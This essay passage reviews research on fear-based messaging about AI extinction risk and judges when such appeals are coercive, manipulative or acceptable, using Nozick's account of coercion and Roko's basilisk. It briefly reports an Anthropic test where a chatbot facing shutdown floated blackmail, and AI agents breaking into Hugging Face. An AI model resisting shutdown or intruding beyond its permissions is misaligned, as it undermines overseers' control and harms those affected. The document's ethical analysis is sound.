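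On average, fear appeals about health seem to change behaviour. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, which found that health messages based on Witte's model had positive effects on behaviour. But the dispute over fear appeals has continued for decades. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the main public health agency in the United States favours them, while some researchers think they work only in rare cases. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* describes another meta-analysis, of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, which found that messages about the benefits of preventing disease were more persuasive than messages about the harm of failing to prevent it. Frightening messages could still work, since a less persuasive message can be better than none.

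The health findings may not carry over to AI. Smokers already know that smoking kills, and they can protect themselves by stopping. A person who reads about human extinction first has to decide whether to believe the warning.

### What people believe and which policies they support

Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, tested different ways of presenting AI risk on 1,200 Americans. She randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three articles. All three said future AI could cause a catastrophe because people misused it or because it escaped their control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

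| Question | Which article had the largest effect | What went with a higher or lower answer |
|---|---|---|
| How high is the risk? | Fear, then mixed, then hope | Feeling afraid went with a higher answer, and finding the article less credible with a lower one |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI? | All three raised support, with no significant difference between them | Believing that regulation would work, finding the article credible and feeling afraid all went with more support |
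| Should some AI development pause for six months? | Fear | Feeling afraid went with more support, and feeling hopeful with less |
| Do you intend to read or talk about AI risk? | Fear and hope both had small effects | Strong feelings of either kind went with a stronger intention |

The fear article had its clearest effect on the most extreme ratings. Of the people who read it, 9 per cent rated the risk of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction as extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk as extremely low.

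The answers about regulation are consistent with Witte's model. The hope article produced the highest average support, though the difference could easily be due to chance, and its readers were more inclined to think regulation would work. The answers about a pause show that hope does not increase support for every proposal. Someone who has just read about promising safety work may reasonably conclude that a pause is unnecessary.

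Johanna urges caution about her results. It was her first study of this kind, and she says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right statistical analyses. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 20 tests of effects that do not exist will produce one significant result on average. Readers of her post added that she used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the articles might explain the results. The comparison between articles is still more reliable than the links in the last column of the table, because she randomly assigned the articles but could not assign people's feelings.

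Two other studies compared people's views before and after they heard or read a warning. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and then answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and Kestin analyse the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

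That change was smaller than it looks. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60 to 60–80 per cent. Fifty-four of the 89 did not change their answer, and the mean rose by only about 6 percentage points. The audience was also self-selected and unusually worried to begin with. Without a comparison group that heard a different talk, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from social pressure to agree with the speaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges this problem, though anonymous answers probably reduced it.

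Newcomers changed their minds most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52 per cent of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic AI risk after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. Field's short texts had no clear effect on people with experience in AI. Warnings may have more influence on people who haven't heard the objections, so a large change among newcomers is weak evidence that the warning is correct.

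In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found that it made little difference. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they also gave a separate group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. The 97 people in this "doomsday" group came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

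The change in answers about society is more reliable than the change in answers about safety testing. The researchers asked the same question about society before and after the reading, and their data were about 147,000 times as likely if the average view had changed as if it had not. For safety testing, the data were only about 37 times as likely. The researchers also asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, without varying which came first, so part of the change may come from the questions. As at Harvard, they compared the doomsday group only with its own earlier answers.

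### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

If people have a limited amount of worry, as Agar and Vilaça fear, a story about extinction might make them care less about the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with a few lines of text, about either existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

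The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this drop was only borderline significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. When they repeated the question with a larger group, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which is not a clear change. Whichever headlines people read, they still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

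These are the best experiments on the question, and they count against the idea that news about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They do not test whether such news takes space from those problems on front pages or parliamentary agendas. Years of coverage might also have effects that reading five headlines does not.

### Which messages people prefer

Messages about existential risk were the least compelling on average in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The survey tested 18 campaign messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best on average,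 followed by those about children.

Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, and he and his co-authors openly want to mobilise the public in favour of AI regulation. They therefore have a reason to find out what works, but also a strategy to defend. They say in their summary that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second from last in some other groups. Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the mental health theme's score, which would otherwise have been average.

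Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the survey compared themes and did not test why people preferred one to another. Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved people who already work on AI safety, and suggest that such people are unusual. If so, a message that most people dislike could still recruit a few very committed ones, and this would not show up in an average score.

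A forced choice measures only which message people prefer, so one message would come first even if none persuaded anyone to sign a petition. Suppose that 20 people in 100 would sign without reading a message, 26 after reading one about extinction and 30 after reading one about jobs. An experiment comparing the extinction message with no message would find that it worked, but a survey asking people to choose between the two messages might well rank it last. Johanna's results and those of Trippenbach and colleagues can therefore both be right.

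In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, reports that environmental harm scored 100, lost jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scale is presumably relative, since the top theme scored exactly 100, so a score of 14 would not mean that 14 per cent of people were willing to act.

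Extinction came last in both countries, but jobs did much better in the American survey. The two studies used different methods and different lists of harms, so the gap may not reflect a difference between the countries. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab said it hoped to run similar experiments in both countries, which would make the comparison easier.

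The LessWrong post also reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British study. If that is right, a message could frighten people without getting them to act. It might also help explain the scores, since people can be angry with a company that uses up their water, while many stories about extinction have no obvious culprit. But the post is a second-hand account by someone who wants campaigners to start with present harms, and it is not entirely reliable. It says that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same foundation's survey but describe this concern as steady at around 60 per cent.

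Both tests took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If abstract dangers do badly because people cannot connect them with anything real, messages about loss of control may do better now. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives this some support. In July and August the polling firm played messages to focus groups whose members used a dial to record their reactions. The story that appealed to both liberals and conservatives began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the break-in, and ended with a future catastrophe. Mentioning extinction may therefore be more persuasive at the end of an argument than at the beginning. But focus groups are too small to establish this, and people can turn a dial in favour of a message without committing to anything.

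### What people go on to do

Even in health research, there can be little evidence about whether fear changes what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated. That study compared two flipcharts about tetanus, one with a fear appeal and one without, and found no difference in how many people had the injection.

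One reason for the gap may be that people can be afraid without knowing what to do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* discusses a theory by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues, who think emotions affect behaviour mainly by helping people learn from what they have done. A driver frightened after overtaking on a dangerous bend remembers the feeling and does not try it again. Fear of extinction cannot work this way, because nobody has a past mistake of that kind to learn from.

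*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on climate change that measured both feelings and conduct. The study analysed the responses of 1,654 American parents who had read about two possible versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some read a factual report, while others read an AI-generated letter written as if by a stranger living in 2050 or by their own child in that year. At the end, each parent could keep a 50-cent bonus or give it to a tree-planting charity.

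Parents who read the letters felt more empathy for people living in 2050, but they were no more supportive of climate policies than those who read the report. The share who donated was 3 percentage points higher after the stranger's letter and 4 points higher after the child's. Differences that small could be due to chance, though the results are also compatible with a rise of nearly 10 points. The letters did not make parents more afraid, so the study did not test the effect of fear. It does show that a message can affect people's feelings without clearly changing what they support or give.

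The researchers tentatively suggest that the letters may have had two opposite effects. Parents who felt more empathy tended to support climate policies more, but the letters also made the good future seem less likely, which could have discouraged them. Witte's model would predict something similar for people who lose hope that action will work. The researchers also excluded nearly a third of the eligible participants because they had not opened both versions of the future. This left 659 people in the report group but only 480 in the group with letters from their children, and those who finished the letters may have differed from those who finished the report.

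Other ways of making people think about the future have done better. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, 2025) compared 17 techniques on 7,624 people. Those that targeted thinking about the future were the best at motivating a wide range of actions, from driving less to volunteering. This is compatible with the result of the letter experiment, because the techniques were different and it is easier to feel motivated to volunteer than to actually volunteer.

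Evidence of what people do about AI is even thinner. More than a quarter of the participants in Social Change Lab's study signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is more than a stated intention, but it takes very little effort, and a total for all participants does not show whether the text about extinction persuaded anyone to sign. Marching is a stronger sign of commitment. PauseAI (2026), one of the organisers, reports that more than 300 people marched through London on 28 February 2026 to demand that AI companies support a pause, and describes the march as the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI.

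The LessWrong post contrasts a London march of about 300 people with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair to the marchers, because marching takes far more time than signing a petition. The petitioners also had a realistic chance of success, since they wanted to stop one local project, while the marchers wanted several of the world's richest companies to change course. The difference in numbers may therefore reflect what people thought they could achieve as much as which danger worried them more.

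Small effects on behavior are also hard to detect. Johanna's fear article raised the share of people who thought the risk extremely high by 7 percentage points. If a third of those extra people decided to write to a politician, and a third of those did so, fewer than one reader in 100 would send a letter because of the article. An experiment with a few hundred people in each group would probably miss this effect, but if a million people read the article, politicians would receive nearly 8,000 more letters. None of these experiments followed people for long enough to count such letters.

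## Judge when using threat as a motivator is wrong

A frightening message can get people to act and still treat them unfairly. An arsonist who shouts "Leave or I'll burn the house down" and a neighbour who shouts "Leave, the house is on fire" both give the people inside a good reason to go. The arsonist is using the danger to control them, while the neighbour is only warning them. People who talk about speculative AI risks can resemble either, and some fit neither case neatly.

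### Threats and warnings

Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what a person does. In *Coercion*, Maximilian Kiener distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation, and notes that it can invalidate consent and excuse wrongdoing. For example, a person who damages a neighbour's car because a gunman orders it is normally less to blame, or not to blame at all.

Most philosophers who write about coercion today start from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version, in which a person P coerces another person Q if and only if:

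1. P aims to keep Q from doing something.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do it.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

Offers can have the same structure as threats, so philosophers tell the two apart by comparing each with a baseline of what would normally happen. A robber who will hurt a woman unless she hands over her purse makes her worse off than normal if she refuses. A travel agent who will provide a holiday only if she pays leaves her no worse off if she refuses. But "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagines a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer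 compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat one another. Alan Wertheimer uses the moral baseline. On his view, a threat coerces someone only if it would leave them worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in.

Someone who gives a warning reports a harm that does not depend on the report. In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, the philosopher Scott Anderson imagines that N plans to beat up M if M does a certain thing, and that L, who had no part in the plan, tells M about it. L's warning may put great pressure on M, but it does not wrong M and may be a great favour. If L made the plan up, L has wronged M by lying. Anderson doubts that it matters whether the lie is about an attacker, a flood or a reward, because the wrong is the deceit.

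By contrast, L may have committed an assault if he credibly bluffs that he will beat M up himself. Anderson compares this difference to the one between fraud and robbery. Someone who makes a threat uses power over the victim, which may come from a weapon or from the victim's knowledge of what similar people have done before. Anderson concludes that every threat of this kind needs a justification, including a state's threat to punish criminals.

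The hardest cases to judge are those where the speaker would cause the harm but might have done so anyway. *Coercion* (2026), a lecturer's handout on Nozick, describes an employer who announces that the business will close if the workers vote for a union. If the employer would rather stay open and has committed to closing only to influence the vote, the announcement is a threat. If the employer would prefer to close after such a vote and is just letting the workers know, it is a warning. People disagree about an employer who really would close but makes the announcement to influence the vote. In a similar case, Nozick thinks a teacher who tells a lazy student he will fail is only warning him. The teacher wants the student to work harder, but would fail him for poor work in any case.

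### The AI, the messenger and the company

Roko's imagined AI would be a threatener, because it would inflict the harm itself to influence people. However, Roko wrote the threat and no AI has communicated it, so on Nozick's conditions the AI does not coerce anybody. A believer could reply that people's ability to predict the AI takes the place of a message. But the threat would still lack the power that Anderson describes, since no AI has ever punished anyone for failing to help create it. It would also fail Wertheimer's test, because people can reasonably refuse. Someone who sped up the building of dangerous AI out of fear of the basilisk therefore could not claim that the AI had forced them to, though real terror might make them less blameworthy.

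Passing on the threat differs from L's warning to M. L's warning helps M avoid a beating, whereas on Roko's reasoning, telling a friend about the threat puts the friend in danger, because the AI punishes people who know about it. Anyone who believes in the basilisk and repeats it is therefore, according to their own beliefs, harming the listener. Anyone who presents it as true without believing it is giving a false warning. Explaining the idea together with the reasons it fails avoids both problems.

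An AI company that says its technology might cause human extinction is not threatening anyone, because it does not intend the harm or make it depend on what the listener does. The company's position also differs from L's, because L had no part in N's plan and the company is helping to create the danger. A factory owner who tells the neighbours that the boiler may explode has been honest with them, but still has to repair the boiler or shut it down. AI companies can answer that their rivals would build the same systems less carefully. If that is true, one company might not make anyone safer by stopping alone, but it would still have to do what it could to make its own systems safe.

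The warning can also work as an advertisement. The magazine New Humanist observed in its Winter 2025 edition that some leaders of AI companies appear to believe that their own superintelligence will save humanity and their rivals' will destroy it. In 2016 Elon Musk accused Google DeepMind of having a philosophy of "one mind to rule the world". He now says people can trust his company, xAI, to develop superintelligence.

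Companies can also make real threats. Suppose one says it will move its research abroad if a legislature passes a safety law. If it would rather stay and has decided to leave only to deter the legislators, it is threatening them. If it would leave because the law made its work unprofitable, it is warning them. Legislators can ask to see the company's accounts to help judge which it is doing.

### What would be wrong with the AI's conduct

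Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust and, according to LessWrong, called it the kind of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarians judge actions by their effect on everyone's total well-being. If the threat made a benevolent superintelligence arrive even one day sooner, it might save about 150,000 lives, and someone who looked only at totals might accept the torture of a few thousand people in exchange.

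One objection is that the people the AI tortured would have done nothing to deserve it. No law required them to give money to the project, and many had good reasons to doubt that it would work. The AI would also punish people for having thought about existential risk. If two people earned the same and gave nothing, it would torture only the one who had read about the risk. Knowing about a danger may make ignoring it worse and justify some blame, but it doesn't come close to justifying torture.

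Immanuel Kant held that people must never treat one another merely as means, but the AI would treat its victims that way. It would punish them only to make its threat effective, not to help them or repair any harm. Prisons also deter people, but Kant justified state coercion as a way to stop people from interfering with the freedom of others, and someone who keeps their own salary is not doing that.

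Roko's AI would also demand too much. It required donors to give all their disposable income, which economists define as everything left after tax, so they would have nothing for food or rent. Governments also collect money under threat of punishment, but they take a share of what people earn, publish the rules in advance and, in a democracy, can lose office over them. Nothing would limit Roko's AI in these ways. John Locke thought that even a magistrate who went beyond his legal powers acted without authority, and that people could resist him as they would a robber.

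Yudkowsky argued that Roko's AI would not be utilitarian or "friendly", his word for a superintelligence that people can trust to promote good ends, because torture and blackmail conflict with human values. This is a fair reply to the claim that a benevolent AI would behave like Roko's, but it does not show that engineers who try to build a friendly AI will succeed. Roko opposed building the AI, so the two men disagreed less about whether the punishment was moral than about which kind of AI would carry it out.

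In a later comment about bargaining, Yudkowsky objected more broadly to threats of this type. He called an agent that threatens to bring about the opposite of whatever its victim values a "utility function inverter". He thinks reasonable agents should oppose inverters because they would not want to live in a world full of them. This objection applies even if one particular threat would do some good, because accepting it encourages others to make more.

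### Objections to human persuaders

Most people who use fear of AI to influence others have no power to carry out a threat, so different objections apply to them. The simplest is that some may not believe what they say. A lie told for the public good is often called a noble lie, after the false story about the citizens' origins that Plato recommends in the *Republic* to keep a city united. In *The Wages of Fear?*, the political theorist Alison McQueen (2018) mentions the economist Thomas Schelling's suggestion that people may have to exaggerate the threat of climate change to get others to act. She does not endorse this, but says that how much misrepresentation a society should accept for the sake of action is an urgent question.

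It is wrong to exaggerate the chance of a catastrophe to win support for preventing it. Suppose a restriction on AI would reduce society's well-being by 10 units but prevent a catastrophe that would reduce it by 100. The restriction is worthwhile if the chance of the catastrophe is above 10 per cent. A campaigner who thinks the chance is 5 per cent but announces 50 per cent is leading people to accept a restriction that the campaigner's own estimate does not support. If the campaigner thinks the chance is 20 per cent, the true figure already justifies the restriction, and lying helps only if people react too weakly to that figure. When they do, the campaigner can make the true figure more vivid, for example by comparing it to the roll of a die. To lie, the campaigner must also be confident enough in an estimate to deny everyone else the chance to question it, and nobody is entitled to that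 much confidence about a speculative risk.

Manipulation is harder to define. On one view McQueen describes, it requires deception, so an accurate warning cannot be manipulative. On another, it means bypassing or subverting someone's reason, which a terrifying picture might do even if it led them to the right conclusion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* gives an example. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, published one about a test at Anthropic, where a chatbot facing shutdown had raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to prevent it. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", using a detail from Anthropic's research paper, after which it reached 10 million views. The new word had some basis in the research, so it was not simply a lie. But many people see a title without watching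 the video, and some may have thought an AI had killed somebody. The change was fair only if people could easily tell the title referred to an experiment.

A warning can also distress people who are already anxious, as the basilisk reportedly did. Unlike someone warning a friend, a video's maker can't see how each viewer reacts. If one viewer in 10,000 panicked, a video with 10 million views would cause about 1,000 people to panic. This is a good reason to leave out gruesome details that add nothing to the argument. The warning itself can still be justified, because people have an interest in knowing about serious dangers, just as patients do in knowing about a bad diagnosis.

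Critics also fear that warnings of extinction will lead to violence. In 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, someone using the suspect's name had written on Substack about Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and others in the industry blamed inflammatory language from "doomers". But OpenAI has an interest in discrediting its critics, and a post about a book does not show that the book caused the attack. Many people have encountered the same warnings without attacking anybody.

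But the worry has some basis. Someone who is certain that a few named people are about to kill everyone, and that nothing lawful can stop them, may think almost any violence is justified. Campaigners can reduce this danger by saying how uncertain the forecast is and by explaining why violence would fail. An attack on one executive's home would not stop the other companies, and it would make peaceful critics easier to dismiss. Campaigners should also distinguish calling for governments to enforce a treaty, which might involve force, from calling for private individuals to use force.

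Fear can lead governments to act badly too. New Humanist warns of a moral panic in which experts treat preventing extinction as a sacred duty and legislators rush through laws that outlast the panic. It cites a 2024 report proposing international monitoring of the computing power used to train advanced models, which the researchers acknowledged could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. The magazine calls for AI laws to be open to public debate and legal challenge, not for governments to do nothing. An expiry date would also force legislators to reconsider such laws once they were calmer.

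Finally, campaigners lose the public's trust when their predictions fail. If 2027 passes without a superintelligence, readers who took the title of *AI 2027* as a forecast may feel deceived and ignore the next warning, even if it is a better one. Trust can also fall for political reasons. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing to opposing camps had polarised the field, so policymakers now see AI safety as something to either embrace or resist.

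### The defence of fear appeals

McQueen defends fear appeals about climate change, and much of her argument can apply to AI. She thinks a good appeal identifies a serious threat to the audience or people they care about, then recommends an effective response they can carry out. A 1987 Australian television advertisement represented AIDS as the Grim Reaper, knocking down ten people with a bowling ball, and warned that the disease could kill more Australians than the Second World War. The advertisement was frightening, but it ended with accurate advice that viewers could follow to protect themselves.

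Critics call such appeals fear-mongering, but McQueen reserves the term for messages that make people more afraid than the evidence warrants. Between 1990 and 1998, for example, American television networks increased their coverage of murder by an estimated 600 per cent while violent crime was falling sharply. She thinks vivid messages from climate campaigners usually bring people's fear closer to what the evidence warrants, because people tend to underestimate the danger. Campaigners against AI risk cannot rely on this reply as much, since nobody knows how much fear is warranted. They can correct someone who has never heard the arguments or who assumes that the risk must be zero, but they cannot claim to be moving people towards an established estimate.

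Another criticism is that fear appeals offer a false choice between disaster and whatever the speaker wants. During the Cold War, Senator Joseph McCarthy asked Americans to choose between destruction by communists and the demands of the security state. McQueen replies that a speaker can describe one danger and several possible responses. A politician worried about a hostile neighbour could suggest negotiations, sanctions, new alliances or military action, and leave voters to debate them. Likewise, a campaigner on AI risk can describe loss of control and then discuss research, outside evaluation and a pause, without claiming that anyone who rejects a pause is choosing extinction.

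McQueen thinks the most serious criticism of appeals to fear is that frightened people may give up. She responds with an idea of "civic fear" based on Aristotle, who advised rulers to "bring distant dangers near" so that citizens would stay alert. Aristotle also observed that people do not deliberate about hopeless things, so fear leads them to think about what to do only if they have some hope. They can have this hope without believing that success is likely, as when an injured hiker knows that she has a 10 per cent chance of survival and still plans her way home. The action they consider can also be hard. On climate change, McQueen thinks citizens may have to join movements and press for political change, which takes courage. She is wary of messages that offer only hope, because people may conclude that technology or somebody else will solve the problem.

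In a footnote she raises the possibility that people who wrongly deny the danger of climate change, or their responsibility for reducing it, have made themselves morally liable to manipulation. She does not defend this view, and it would be a poor excuse for manipulating people about AI, because many who doubt that superintelligence will turn on humanity have studied the arguments and reached a reasonable conclusion. A campaigner who bypassed their judgement would be treating disagreement as a fault.

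There is also a case for stating an alarming belief openly. People who think AI may kill everyone, but talk only about a milder problem because it sounds more respectable, hide their real reasons, and their proposals may then make little sense. If they say what they believe, listeners can challenge it. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic who founded the research organisation Palisade Research, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he says to strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." The sentence is blunt, but "I think" and "might" show that this is his opinion and that he is not certain. Without those words, he would be presenting a disputed judgement as a fact.

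People can be open about their worries without raising extinction in every conversation. Someone who worries about both jobs and extinction can talk to a trade union about jobs without deceiving anyone. But if the union asked why they were campaigning, pretending that jobs were their only concern would be deceptive.

### Disputes over motive

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them. He mentions a large British study, probably Social Change Lab's, which found that warnings about extinction did badly and environmental concerns did better. He therefore expects a flood of messages about the environment and AI in warfare. He thinks the public already exaggerates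 the harm data centres do, and compares this to the fear of nuclear power. In his account, oil companies encouraged that fear for years, and the resulting reliance on other fuels led to millions of early deaths from air pollution.

Testing messages is not dishonest in itself. A hospital, for example, could test two leaflets and use the one that persuades more patients to finish their antibiotics. Testing becomes dishonest when the results determine what campaigners claim to believe. A group that privately thought data centres did little environmental harm, but campaigned against them because the message scored well, would be deceiving the public. Ng gives no example of an organisation that has done this. He judges a group by whether its position is consistent or changes with whatever will sway the public at the moment. This is a sensible test, and he applies it in part to industry too, since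 he accuses large AI companies of exaggerating danger to block open-source competitors.

Paying people to spread a message raises a similar question. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid for in partnership with a creator received 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley required the creators it supported to devote 60 per cent of their content to AI's effects on society for eight weeks. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, defends such work by saying that the public knows very little about the danger and gets much of its information from online creators.

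Payment does not make a claim false, and campaigns of every kind buy advertising. But viewers need to know who paid, and creators should not pretend to be afraid. Hank Green, a popular science presenter, made a paid post with ControlAI but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us. He said he wanted to show his viewers a variety of views, which he can do honestly if he discloses the sponsorship and presents the argument as other people's. A title ControlAI used with its partners, "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", is harder to defend, because nothing a viewer can do in 17 seconds has more than a tiny chance of preventing extinction.

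Other critics think talk of extinction serves the AI companies themselves. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts them with the tobacco companies, whose executives met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, instead draw attention to future dangers so that present ones look smaller and only the companies seem able to control the technology. Several of them, including Musk, signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, but none paused. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the voluntary rules that American companies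 had written. Kayser-Bril thinks the AI executives probably seized an opportunity rather than agreeing on a secret plan.

This sequence of events fits his explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that politicians became worried because AI was improving quickly and well-known scientists were alarmed. Fear of superintelligence is also much older than the companies. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about extinction did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms, though parliaments may respond differently. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump attack the AI safety movement as "doomers" who hold back American progress. Companies would be unlikely to pay for such attacks if they thought the movement's warnings helped them.

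A narrower version of Kayser-Bril's account could still be right despite this objection. A company may benefit from the belief that its product is immensely powerful and still oppose any law that would bind it. New Humanist reports that OpenAI helped defeat a California bill in 2024 meant to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The best evidence of a company's sincerity is therefore whether it supports rules that go against its own interests. Daniel Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI safety advocates are not raising the alarm to help the companies. He said many of them risk being too friendly with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

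All of these disputes concern whether to trust the speaker. A speaker's bad motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but the claim may still be true.

### Conditions for a permissible fear appeal

A fear appeal about a speculative risk should meet four conditions. First, speakers should believe what they say and not hide their main reason for saying it. Second, they should state how uncertain the danger is and that informed people disagree about it, so that listeners can judge for themselves. Third, the appeal should be proportionate. Its language should be no more frightening than the evidence warrants, and it should not ask for a sacrifice that the listener's likely contribution could not justify. Fourth, it should give listeners something useful to do and be honest about how much difference it would make, which protects them from despair and makes them less likely to turn to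 worse actions.

The following message would be acceptable from someone who believed it:

> I think people could lose control of advanced AI in the next few decades, and that this might kill everyone. I'd guess the chance is about one in twenty, but nobody can calculate it, and many experts think it is much lower. I want the government to require independent tests before companies release their most powerful systems. If you agree, please write to your representative. Your letter is unlikely to change the law unless many other people write too.

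The message is alarming, but readers can easily disagree with it. They can ask where the one-in-twenty estimate comes from, or accept the danger but prefer a different way to address it. The writer asks for half an hour of their time. The message would become unacceptable if the writer privately thought the chance was one in a million, replaced "might" with "will", or told every reader to leave their job. Even as it stands, it would be cruel to send to someone already having panic attacks about AI.

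A message based on the basilisk would be unacceptable:

Someone could threaten readers by claiming that the AI that will rule the future will know they read the message, and will torture them forever unless they give everything they have to help build it and tell all their friends.

The writer presents a baseless claim as certain and demands everything the reader owns. The recommended action would not make anyone safer, and by the writer's own account, telling friends would put them in danger too. A writer who did not believe the threat would also be lying, but the message would be unacceptable even if the writer believed it.

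An AI company could also publish the acceptable message, but it would have to add what it was itself doing about the danger. The company can do more than a reader, who can only write a letter, because it can pay for the independent tests and delay a release if the results are bad.
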